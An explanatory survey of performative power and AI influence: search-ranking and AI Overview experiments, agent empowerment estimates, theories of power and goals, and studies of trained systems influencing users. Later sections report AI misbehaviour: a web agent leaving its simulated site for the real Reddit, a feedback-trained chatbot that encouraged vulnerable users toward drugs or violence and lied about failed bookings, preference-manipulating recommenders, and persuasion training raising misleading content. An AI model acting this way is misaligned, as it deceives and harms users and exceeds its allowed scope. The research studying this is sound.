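### Swapping the top two items

Hardt and colleagues derive a lower bound on performative power from the effect of an item's position on a page. Suppose a platform scores every item for each viewer and puts the two highest-scoring items in two slots, the higher-scoring one first. The action set contains every scoring rule that changes each current score by no more than the largest gap between any viewer's top two scores. One of these rules therefore swaps the top two items for every viewer.

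Let β be the size of the resulting change in the share of viewers who consume the item that was originally first. Each viewer's data are the probabilities of consuming each item, and the distance adds up the changes in those probabilities. A viewer's distance is therefore at least the change for the first item alone. Taking the average of these changes before removing the sign can only make the result smaller, so

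P ≥ average distance under the swap ≥ β.

The bound can be tightened if consuming nothing counts as an option. Each viewer's probabilities then add up to 1, so any probability the first item loses goes to the other options. The distance is therefore at least twice the change for the first item, and P is at least 2β.

Experiments usually swap items for only some viewers at a time, whereas P concerns an action that affects everyone. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that what a person consumes depends only on what the platform shows that person. This assumption is plausible for search advertisements, less plausible for videos that friends send each other, and false for drivers who share a road. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that without it, an investigator would have to apply the action to the whole population at once.

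Hardt and colleagues apply the bound to a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, so P is at least 0.0048 if each search counts as a viewer. That increase is 21% of the second slot's average click rate of 0.0233. Hardt and colleagues call this a substantial ability to shape which advertisements people click, but it amounts to about one extra click in 200 searches.

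The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. This design measures the effect only where two advertisements had nearly equal scores. The theorem requires the average effect over all searches, which could be larger or smaller.

### An experiment on search users

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran an experiment with a Chrome extension that rearranges search results before the user sees them. They recruited 85 people personally or by email and collected 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. After discarding clicks from each person's first four days and from pages that the extension couldn't read reliably, they had 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google and the rest on Bing.

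For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three ordinary results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or combined hiding with a swap. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and repeating a search gave the same arrangement.

| Change | Share of clicks lost, in percentage points | Loss relative to the usual share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first result moves to second place | 19 | 44% |
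| Google's first result moves to third place | 27 | 63% |
| Google's second result moves to third place | 6 | 39% |
| Bing's first result moves to second place | 26 | 53% |

On Google, the first result normally received 43% of clicks, and moving it down one place reduced its share to 24%. The Bing figures are much less certain because they come from only about 600 searches.

If the data record whether a click goes to Google's usual first result, performative power over these searches is at least 0.27, because moving that result to third place cuts its click share from 43% to 16%. The average distance for that move could be larger, because some people might click the result only when it is in third place. The bounds from the forecaster example put that distance between 0.27 and 0.59.

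In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged relevance by clicks alone could therefore conclude from its own data that almost any of these orders was right. But relevance mattered too, since Google's usual first result received more clicks in first place than its usual second or third result did when moved there.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the experiment with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping-comparison services in search results while displaying its own in prominent boxes. The extension couldn't add boxes, so the researchers used a page with the advertisements and boxes hidden as the reference state. Compared with that state, showing the advertisements and boxes and moving the first result down one place reduced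 its clicks by 66% on searches where Google normally shows a shopping box. Their figures imply that the move alone reduced its clicks by about 39% compared with Google's usual page, which already has the advertisements and boxes.

They also sketch how an effect on clicks could translate into an effect on a rival site's total traffic. Suppose 80% of the site's visits come from Google, and 70% of those come when the site is in the top two results. If Google can redirect about 53% of the visits from those positions, it can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of all the site's visits. The 53% is the measured 66% reduced by a fifth, to allow for a smaller effect in second place. The result is only an illustration, since the experiment didn't record which sites people visited.

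The participants were a convenience sample, so these percentages may not apply to search users in general. The extension also recorded only searches that led to a click, and would have missed people who gave up.

Another limitation is that participants still saw Google's usual order much of the time, so they had little reason to stop trusting the first result. If Google put a worse result first on every search, people might learn to look further down, and the effect could shrink. The researchers assume that an altered page doesn't change how someone responds to later searches, and they kept the changes mild to make this plausible. In the Commission's investigation, an experiment on Bing with larger changes had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

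### AI answers above the results

Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026) reports that a panel of users clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The comparison is observational, so it can't show whether the summaries caused the difference. Google may show them for the kinds of questions that people would settle without a click anyway.

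Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, separated these explanations with a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States and used a browser extension to record their searches for two weeks. One group used Google as usual. In another, the extension removed every summary and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

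The two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% of these triggered a summary.

| | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

The table covers only searches that triggered a summary. In the other searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the groups didn't differ significantly. The summaries therefore reduced clicks to outside websites by about 38%. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports a figure of 39.8% from a June revision of the paper. Agarwal and Sen found no measurable improvement in how easily people thought they could find information.

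Hiding the summaries is one of the actions Google can take, so these results give another lower bound on its performative power. Measured in clicks to outside websites, that power is at least 0.24 clicks per search among searches that trigger a summary, and at least about 0.1 clicks per search over all searches.

A simple observational comparison would have been nearly right here, but nobody could have known that without the experiment. In the group that used Google as usual, searches with a summary led to 0.25 fewer outside clicks than searches without one, compared with an experimental effect of 0.24. For the share of searches without an outside click, the observational difference was 22 percentage points and the experimental effect was 18.

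### Estimating a language-model agent's empowerment

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, start from logs of what an agent saw and did. They estimate a form of effective empowerment that weights each action by how often the agent takes it. For an agent that takes action a in state s and is later in state s*, the quantity is the average of

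log₂ [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)].

This is positive when the action made the later state s* more likely than it was given the starting state s alone. The number of steps between s and s* is random, with shorter gaps more likely.

Counting how often each state follows each action works in a small grid but not on the web, where pages rarely repeat exactly. Song and colleagues instead train a neural network to identify which page actually followed, given a set that also includes pages from other logs. The network learns one score for how well a later page fits the current page and action, and another for how well it fits the current page alone. The difference between the two scores approximates the logarithm above.

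The researchers first tested the method on a grid with movable boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the answer directly. The method's estimates and the calculated values had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When the researchers described the grid in varied English sentences, the method's typical error was about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

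In these games, agents with higher estimates also tended to earn more reward. Both the estimates and the reward fell when the researchers stopped instructing the agents to reason step by step. The estimate for the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

The estimates tracked reward less closely in more realistic settings. Song and colleagues ran four language models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The estimates rose with reward on three of the four sites, but not on a shopping site where the tasks also required reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation was 0.39. In a customer-service test with six combinations, it was 0.71. Samples this small often produce such correlations by chance, but simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited, tracked reward less well.

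Two of the failures resemble the earlier example of the taxi with a thousand light colours. In about 40% of its runs, one model left a simulated copy of Reddit and went to outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, which raised its estimate even though it failed its tasks. In the customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and their estimates were higher than those of a larger model.

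### Right and wrong passwords

In another test, an agent had to find a username and password on a separate page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.154 bits for typing a valid password and −0.112 bits for typing an invalid one. Song and colleagues suggest that such estimates could help monitor agents for pivotal actions, such as gaining access to a restricted system, without anyone having to list those actions in advance.

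True mutual information can't be negative. The logarithm for a single later state is negative if the action made that state less likely, but the average over all the states that might follow an action is at least zero. An estimated average can still be negative if the logs contain too few cases or if the errors in the network's two scores don't cancel. Song and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound that happens to fall below zero. However, they compute it by subtracting one approximate score from another, so it can also be higher than the true value.

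The average for invalid passwords must therefore be wrong by at least 0.112 bits, which is almost as large as the estimate for valid ones. The difference between the two averages is statistically significant, so their ranking is more trustworthy than either value.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't measure access. Suppose an agent types the right password 80% of the time and gets in, and otherwise stays locked out for the rest of the run. The right password then scores log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, while the wrong one scores log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits, because being locked out is less likely. Song and colleagues' low estimates for invalid passwords may mean that failure was often predictable from the page or that agents could try again, or they may partly be errors.

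Researchers who rely on logs can also mistake the effect of an agent's goal for the effect of its action. Suppose an agent goes to page A in half of its runs and page B in the other half, and begins each run by writing its destination in a file that it never reads. The note predicts the destination, so it scores 1 bit, but the agent would still go to the same page if an experimenter made it write the other one. To measure causal influence, researchers would have to replace some of the agent's actions at random, much as the browser extensions changed some of the pages.

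### Why neither number converts into the other

The search experiments change what people see and record what they do, so they measure how much an operator changed people's behavior, in clicks. The agent study records an agent's actions and the states that follow, without intervening while the agent works. It measures how much the agent's choices reveal about its own future, in bits, whether or not the agent affected anyone.

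Even for the same search engine and the same users, the same change in click share can correspond to different numbers of bits. Suppose an engine uses its normal order half of the time and swaps the top two results the other half. If the original first result gets 43% of clicks in the normal order and 24% in the swapped order, knowing whether a click went to that result gives about 0.03 bits of information about the order. If the shares were 19% and zero, the difference would still be 19 points, but the click would give about 0.10 bits. An investigator therefore needs both click rates to calculate the bits, and can't recover either rate from the bits alone.

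Song and colleagues' estimate also measures the influence an agent exerts, whereas performative power measures the influence it could exert. If an agent could log in but never tries, the estimate doesn't count that ability.

### How little one tested action reveals

A lower bound from one action doesn't show how much larger the supremum might be. Moving Google's first result to second place reduced its click share by 19 percentage points. No experiment is needed to know that deleting the result would remove all 43 points of its share, so the supremum is at least 0.43 if the action set includes deletion.

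A result of zero is equally uninformative. Agarwal and Sen found that hiding summaries made no difference when they would have appeared lower on the page, but nearly doubled outside clicks when they would have appeared at the top. Google doesn't choose the position at random, so different kinds of search may explain part of this contrast. But a researcher who had studied only the lower summaries would have obtained a lower bound of zero on Google's power, even though Google has considerable power over the same users.

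Experiments also tend to leave out the strongest actions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose changes that users wouldn't notice. Agarwal and Sen tried a drastic change in a third group, sending all their searches to Google's conversational AI. Many more of these participants dropped out, and some installed other software to get around the change, so the researchers treat the results as exploratory. Leaving limits an operator's power, but it also makes the effect on those who remain hard to interpret.

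The problem is smaller when the question is about one past decision, as in the shopping case, because the investigator then only needs an experiment that closely imitates that decision.

Empowerment has a similar gap between what an agent does and the most it could do. In the grid and the Tower of Hanoi, Song and colleagues calculated the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and found that agents achieved a smaller share of it as the games became harder. On the web, the maximum is unknown because nobody can list all the possible actions and their results. The true effective empowerment would be a lower bound on the maximum, but the estimate of it can be too high and so may not be a lower bound.

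## Whether a system can steer without a goal

The search experiments gave lower bounds on Google's power without requiring knowledge of its objective. This was possible because Hardt and colleagues define performative power as a supremum over possible actions, and the formula has no term for an objective. Suppose a local radio station announces every morning that the ring road is clear, using a message from an old computer program that nobody has touched for years. Drivers trust the station and would stay off the road if it announced a jam. Performative power over those drivers is large even though neither the program nor the message has a goal, so a system can seem to have a large capacity to steer without one.

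The weak point of this argument is the word "possible". The jam announcement counts only if it belongs to the action set, which is supposed to contain what somebody can do, and a program with only one message can't announce a jam.

### Whose capacity it is

Suppose 40% of drivers take the ring road when they hear no forecast, 60% when the station says it is clear, and 10% when the station announces a jam. Suppose also that each message moves everyone who responds to it in the same direction, so the differences between these shares are the average distances. Performative power then depends on whose actions the investigator considers.

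| Whose capacity | Reference state | Available messages | Performative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The station's manager | "Clear" | "Clear" or "jam" | 0.5 |
| The program | "Clear" | "Clear" | 0 |
| The published forecast | No forecast | "Clear" | 0.2 |

The manager can steer drivers, but the program can't. An intruder who broke into the station's computer would have the manager's options, and would also have the manager's power until someone noticed. If the station switched to a program that announced a jam whenever roadside sensors counted enough cars, anyone able to tamper with the sensors would have some of that power too.

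The last row attributes power to the forecast itself. *Performative Power in Science*, by the philosopher van Basshuysen, also attributes power to scientific models, predictions and classifications. Their performative power is their capacity to influence what they represent. It depends on how many people they reach, whether those people accept them, and whether they are relevant to anything those people might do. For example, a prediction that a cryptocurrency will soar has no effect if it reaches only people who would never buy one, even if they all believe it.

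Van Basshuysen compares outcomes with what would have happened if nobody had published the prediction. To measure a source's power, he plots the outcome for every value the source might predict and takes the area between this curve and the no-publication baseline. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if nobody publishes a prediction, and a run on the bank would raise this to 98%. A famous think tank can start a run by predicting a 50% or higher chance of failure, while an obscure one has to predict at least 80%. The area is 0.48 for the famous think tank and 0.19 for the obscure one. If both can publish any number, the largest possible effect is 0.96 for each, so they have equal power by Hardt and colleagues' definition. The area covers every prediction a source might make, so it measures more than the effect of one prediction that is already public.

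A published result can have effects its authors no longer control. Van Basshuysen's example is a 2010 paper in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff linked public debt above 90% of GDP to negative growth. Advocates of austerity used the finding for years before Thomas Herndon and colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in 2013. Van Basshuysen holds scientists accountable for the quality of their research, but thinks responsibility for the research's performative power should be shared more widely in a democratic society.

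### Intention in theories of power

Russell's *Power* (1938) defines power as "the production of intended effects", so unplanned effects don't count. One person has more power than another with similar desires if they achieve everything the other does and more. But if two artists both want to paint well and get rich, and one only paints well while the other only gets rich, there is no way to say which has more power. Russell's ranking is therefore a partial order, like the inclusion orders of Oberman and Tarsney, but it compares what people achieve instead of what they could achieve. By Russell's definition, the radio program has no power, and the manager has none over traffic until they try to move it and succeed.

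Requiring intention or desire helps separate power from luck. The political theorist Brian Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. If a shopkeeper on the ring road wants more passing traffic and gets it because of the radio forecast, the shopkeeper is lucky but not powerful.

In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) reply to Barry that people often exercise power unintentionally. Investors can put people out of work without ever having heard of them, and officials can follow a procedure without foreseeing its consequences. Lukes and Haglund also count failures to act, if the person could have acted and could be held responsible for not acting. By that standard, the station manager may be exercising power just by leaving the old program running.

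These examples don't show that something without any goals can have power. Investors and officials have intentions, even if they don't intend these particular effects. Lukes and Haglund also think it would be odd to speak of power that worked to the overall disadvantage of the powerful, which assumes that the powerful have interests. Their reply therefore supports attributing power to the manager, even over effects the manager doesn't intend, but not to the program.

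Russell's definition also makes power depend on success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Morriss shares Lukes's later view of power as a potential that may go unused. Morriss also warned against the "vehicle fallacy" of equating power with the resources that give rise to it. The station's large, trusting audience is a resource that gives the manager the ability to move traffic, but it is not itself that ability.

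The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that an unused power can be a wrong. In his view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), a slaveholder who never interferes with the people he enslaves still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he chose. A kind character or a promise doesn't change this, but an external check can. Similarly, a platform's promise never to use its most powerful action leaves its performative power unchanged, whereas a law that prevents the action removes it from the action set.

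Critics object that this makes domination trivially common, because a strong but gentle neighbour could overpower almost anyone. One answer is to count only what a person can do without risking punishment. Investigators can limit an action set in the same way, for instance by leaving out announcements that would get the station manager fired.

Pettit also thinks that only agents can dominate, though he counts groups organised well enough to act together as agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that tests this view, in which warehouse software assigns the work and cuts the hours of anyone who falls behind, and workers can't contest its decisions. On Pettit's view, other people dominate the workers through the software. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan hold that social systems can themselves dominate. The dispute affects who should answer for the workers' situation,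 but not how much a new rule in the software would change their behaviour.

### Equal power, different incentives

Two systems can have the same power even if only one of them gains anything by using it. Suppose two video sites forecast the chance that a visitor will watch a clip, and display the clip more prominently when the forecast is higher. Each site can forecast either 60% or 90%. Every visitor then has a 60% chance of watching if the forecast is 60%, and an 85% chance if it is 90%. Both sites currently forecast 60%. If the data are visitors' probabilities of watching, each site has a performative power of 0.25.

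The first site's operator scores forecasts on records from last month, when 60% of visitors watched. The second site's operator scores them on what visitors do after the forecast. Both use squared error, so a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Error on last month's records (first site) | Error on the viewing it causes (second site) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The best forecast is 60% for the first site and 90% for the second. The second site has an instrumental control incentive on viewing, meaning that changing what visitors watch is a means to a better score. If its forecast stayed at 90% but visitors behaved as they would have after a forecast of 60%, the error would rise from 0.13 to 0.33, so the 90% forecast is worthwhile only because it changes viewing. The first site has no such incentive, because the path from forecast to score in its causal diagram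 doesn't go through viewing.

Even without this incentive, a site can substantially change its audience's behavior by retraining on new data. Suppose 20% of visitors watch a clip when the site makes no forecast, and each percentage point in the forecast raises that share by 0.75 points. The first model learns from the original data and forecasts 20%, which leads 35% to watch. The next model learns from the new data and forecasts 35%, which leads about 46% to watch. After ten models, the share is about 77%, and further retraining brings it closer to 80%. The operator scores each model on data collected before its release, so no model improves its score by enlarging the audience.

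Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that explains this convergence. Retraining approaches a single stable point if the data don't respond too strongly to the model and the loss function is suitably curved and smooth. For squared error on a single forecast, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most the rate at which viewing responds to the forecast. Here that rate is 0.75, so the forecast's distance from 80% shrinks from 60 points to 45 and then to about 34.

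The audience settles at 80% because of how visitors respond, not because the procedure favours a large audience. Suppose instead that 80% of visitors watch when the forecast is 0%, and each percentage point added to the forecast reduces the audience by 0.75 points. A system aimed at keeping the audience at 80% would then forecast 0%. Retraining would settle at about 46%, where the forecast again matches the share of visitors who watch.

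### When an adviser builds reliance

An incentive can also be too weak to affect behaviour. In Oberman's model of an adviser that earns approval, the adviser chooses in each round between the most helpful answer and a message that builds reliance, such as flattery. Reliance is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The model has five parameters:

- α is the extra approval per round that the adviser would earn if reliance rose from 0 to 1.
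- c is the approval that the adviser gives up in a round by building reliance instead of giving the most helpful answer.
- η is the share of the remaining gap to full reliance that one reliance-building message closes.
- δ is the share of reliance that fades each round.
- γ is the discount factor.

Starting from no reliance, one reliance-building message costs c now and raises reliance by η. This adds αη to approval in the next round, αη(1 − δ) in the round after that, and so on. The discounted total is αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), which is greater than c when

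γ > c/(αη + c(1 − δ)).

With α = 1, c = η = 0.1 and δ = 0, the threshold for γ is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. If γ is 0.45, the best strategy is always to give the helpful answer. If γ is 0.55, the adviser builds reliance for two rounds, to 10% and then 19%, and stops because the gain from closing another tenth of the remaining gap to 100% would no longer outweigh the loss. If γ is 0.9, it builds reliance for 21 rounds, to 89%. If reliance fades by 5% per round, the threshold rises to 0.51.

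On the first day, the adviser has the same power over the person's next action whether γ is 0.45 or 0.55. Strictly speaking, it also has an instrumental control incentive on reliance in both cases, because more reliance would raise its score if it could get it without giving anything up. Whether the gain outweighs what it must give up depends on which side of the threshold γ falls.

Oberman argues that a system that can only talk can still have a goal, since anything optimized for approval has one. But the threshold applies to an adviser that plans optimally, and the model assumes that the adviser loses some approval by building reliance. If people approved of flattery more than of the helpful answer, c would be negative. Even an adviser that ignored the future would then flatter them every time, and their reliance would grow as a side effect.

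Oberman also considers an adviser that only echoes what the person would have chosen anyway. Suppose someone always chooses a hard task worth 1 over an easy one worth 0, and their reliance is 80%. With the echoing adviser, they still get 1 in every round. But they can guarantee themselves only 0.2 on average, because other messages could direct them to the easy task 80% of the time. The adviser's influence is 0.8 even though it has changed nothing. Oberman measures people's power by what they can guarantee, and describes this as a quantitative version of Pettit's idea of freedom.

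As with the radio program, the result depends on who could send the other messages. If the software can only echo, it has no power of its own, and the power of 0.8 belongs to whoever could alter or replace the software.

### How to tell whether a system has a goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

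Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right and slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by going right and 30% by going left. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns of the change, it will start going left. Their algorithms use experiments like this to identify which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its objectives.

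Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what is included in it. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat won't adapt, but designers who had known about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent once training has ended, although the training process is.

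Neither video site's deployed model adapts, so neither model is an agent by this definition. But if high forecasts started to put visitors off, the second site's procedure for choosing forecasts could select a different one. The first site's procedure would still select 60%, because it uses only last month's records. Repeated retraining is harder to classify because its forecasts change when visitors respond differently, but the changes keep the forecasts accurate rather than maintain a particular level of viewing.

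In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random. For every level of success the system could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour and subtract the score of a uniform guess from its score.

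Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because always avoiding it is just as unlikely to be an accident as always approaching it.

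MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect. However, a system can affect an outcome without being goal-directed towards it. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to recommend road A or road B, and every driver obeys. Its goal-directedness is zero for every possible goal, because a uniform guess predicts its recommendation as well as anything can. But changing the recommendation would change every driver's route, so its performative power is 1.

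This measure can also attribute a goal to a system that has none. If an analyst treats "clear" and "jam" as the radio program's two options, the program behaves exactly like a system trying to fill the ring road, and it scores the maximum of 0.69 for that goal. Suppose that on half of all days drivers do the opposite of what they hear, and the program receives a signal on those days. A system trying to fill the ring road would then announce a jam on those days. The program still announces "clear", so its score for that goal falls to zero. Testing a system under varied conditions can therefore distinguish a goal from a fixed behavior.

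*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and questions whether researchers can find goals by examining a model's internal states. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. MacDermott and colleagues already accept that goals depend partly on the observer. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On that view, a system has no goal if attributing one would not help to predict its behaviour, which is still true of the coin-tossing forecaster.

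### Whether empowerment and POWER presuppose an agent

Neither empowerment nor POWER requires a system to have a goal. The coin-tossing forecaster has as much empowerment as one that chooses its recommendations carefully, if both have the same options and sensor. The goals in POWER are hypothetical, so a robot without a reward function can still be in a state with high POWER.

Empowerment assumes a choice of actions, and so does POWER, at least if it is corrected for luck. The station manager, who can choose between two messages, has 0.22 bits of empowerment over a driver's choice of road. The program has zero empowerment, as does the app that could only recommend road B. The published forecast also has zero empowerment, although its performative power is 0.2.

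## Experiments on when trained systems come to use their influence

A system that would score higher by influencing people may never do so, because it may not learn how during training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when systems do learn this. In the paper's terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the training method would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* otherwise. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

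One concern is *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a system's data that its own behaviour causes. A recommender's designers may want it only to learn users' preferences, but scoring it on accuracy also rewards it for making those preferences easier to predict.

### A game against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues tested training methods on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each learner plays against its own previous move.

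| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so learners were supposed to ignore later rewards and defect. A learner that cooperated would give up reward now to improve its future situation.

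With ordinary training, learners almost never settled on cooperating. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs 10, 100 or 1,000 learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations with frequent copying, learners often cooperated, although the rewards and the discount factor were unchanged. The outer loop ranked learners by their reward in the last round before copying. By then, learners that had been cooperating earned about 0 and those that had been defecting earned −0.5, so cooperators were more likely to be copied.

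*Context swapping* mostly prevented this by moving each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next. Cooperation fell to nearly its original level, though it still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and copying after every round.

Systems can also come to use their influence without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, produced mostly cooperative learners in 10 of 30 runs that had no outer loop. These learners usually repeated their last move, so they mostly compared repeated cooperation, worth 0, with repeated defection, worth −0.5. Cooperation emerged only when the researchers chose a particular starting memory and first state.

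In the population experiments, each learner's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting. That number can't represent the next round or a plan to improve it, so training selected for influence over the future without giving any learner a goal.

Developers could create a similar outer loop by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that choosing between versions of a predictor by their errors after deployment would create pressure to steer the world, even if each version had learned only from old data.

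### Recommenders that change their audience

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the site shows a user an article at the top of the page, users of that type become more interested in its topic. Users who like what they see also visit more often. A small neural network learns to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, which used accuracy to decide which networks to copy.

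With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed sooner and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Networks trained with the outer loop had changed their audience more than equally accurate networks trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below 60%. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one in the game, because a change in the audience can itself raise accuracy. Context swapping didn't help here, perhaps because the copies of the site developed different audiences that needed different recommendations.

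Even the networks without an outer loop changed their audience, because the researchers had built that effect into the simulated users. The simulation shows that the training loop can affect how much a recommender uses its capacity to change its audience, but not that real recommenders have this capacity.

The planning horizon can have a similar effect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences drift towards what they expect the system to offer. Some preferences make users' choices more predictable, which lets a recommender get more engagement. The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximizes immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a longer period. A third also planned ahead, but was also rewarded for recommendations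 that suited the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if they had seen random content.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender gained 31% more engagement than the myopic one, with items that had almost no value under the users' original preferences. All three recommenders had the same performative power over preferences because they could choose from the same six mixes of content for the same users. The myopic recommender pushed preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less strongly. Its influence was a side effect, since it was not rewarded for later engagement.

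Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. Their results are evidence that this can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens on real platforms.

### Language models trained on ratings

Researchers have since moved from recommenders to chatbots, which can learn directly from users' reactions. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Han and colleagues that learned from positive reactions in real traffic. This training improved results with live users but also created pressure to exploit flaws in the reward.

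Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on feedback from simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training, held conversations about therapy, booking travel, a risky action the user was considering, and politics. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process.

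Within a few rounds, the chatbot encouraged therapy users to take drugs or commit violence if they wanted to, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. In a further experiment, only 2% of therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify the susceptible users when their descriptions gave clues other than gullibility.

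Two remedies had limited success:

- **Safety data.** The researchers mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly fell, but the chatbot did better on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence.
- **Filtering.** Another language model removed harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling.

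Only some of the four settings create an incentive to change what users do. In the therapy setting, the user rates a single reply, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by saying what the user wants to hear, whether or not the user acts on it. In the advice conversations, users who take the risky action enjoy it and then give higher ratings. The chatbot therefore has an instrumental control incentive, because persuading users to act is a means to a higher rating. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the action. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it makes harmful actions pleasant.

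The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so this behaviour didn't require the long horizon at which Oberman's adviser starts to build reliance. Training over up to ten steps was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm.

Training that directly rewards persuasion can make models dishonest as a side effect. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters who chose between competing messages. The models learned from the winning messages and, in the version shown here, from the audience's comments.

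| Model and task | Misleading messages before training | After training | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 50.5% |
| Llama, sales | 2.28% | 2.60% | 55.9% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 53.0% |
| Llama, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 54.9% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 57.5% |
| Llama, social media | 7.78% | 5.53% | 52.4% |

Llama's social media posts became more persuasive and less misleading, so winning didn't always depend on dishonesty. With a simpler training method that ignored the comments, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate was only 50.1%. People who compared Llama's product descriptions from before and after training preferred the new ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so some of what the model learned also works on real people.

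### Ratings in real conversations

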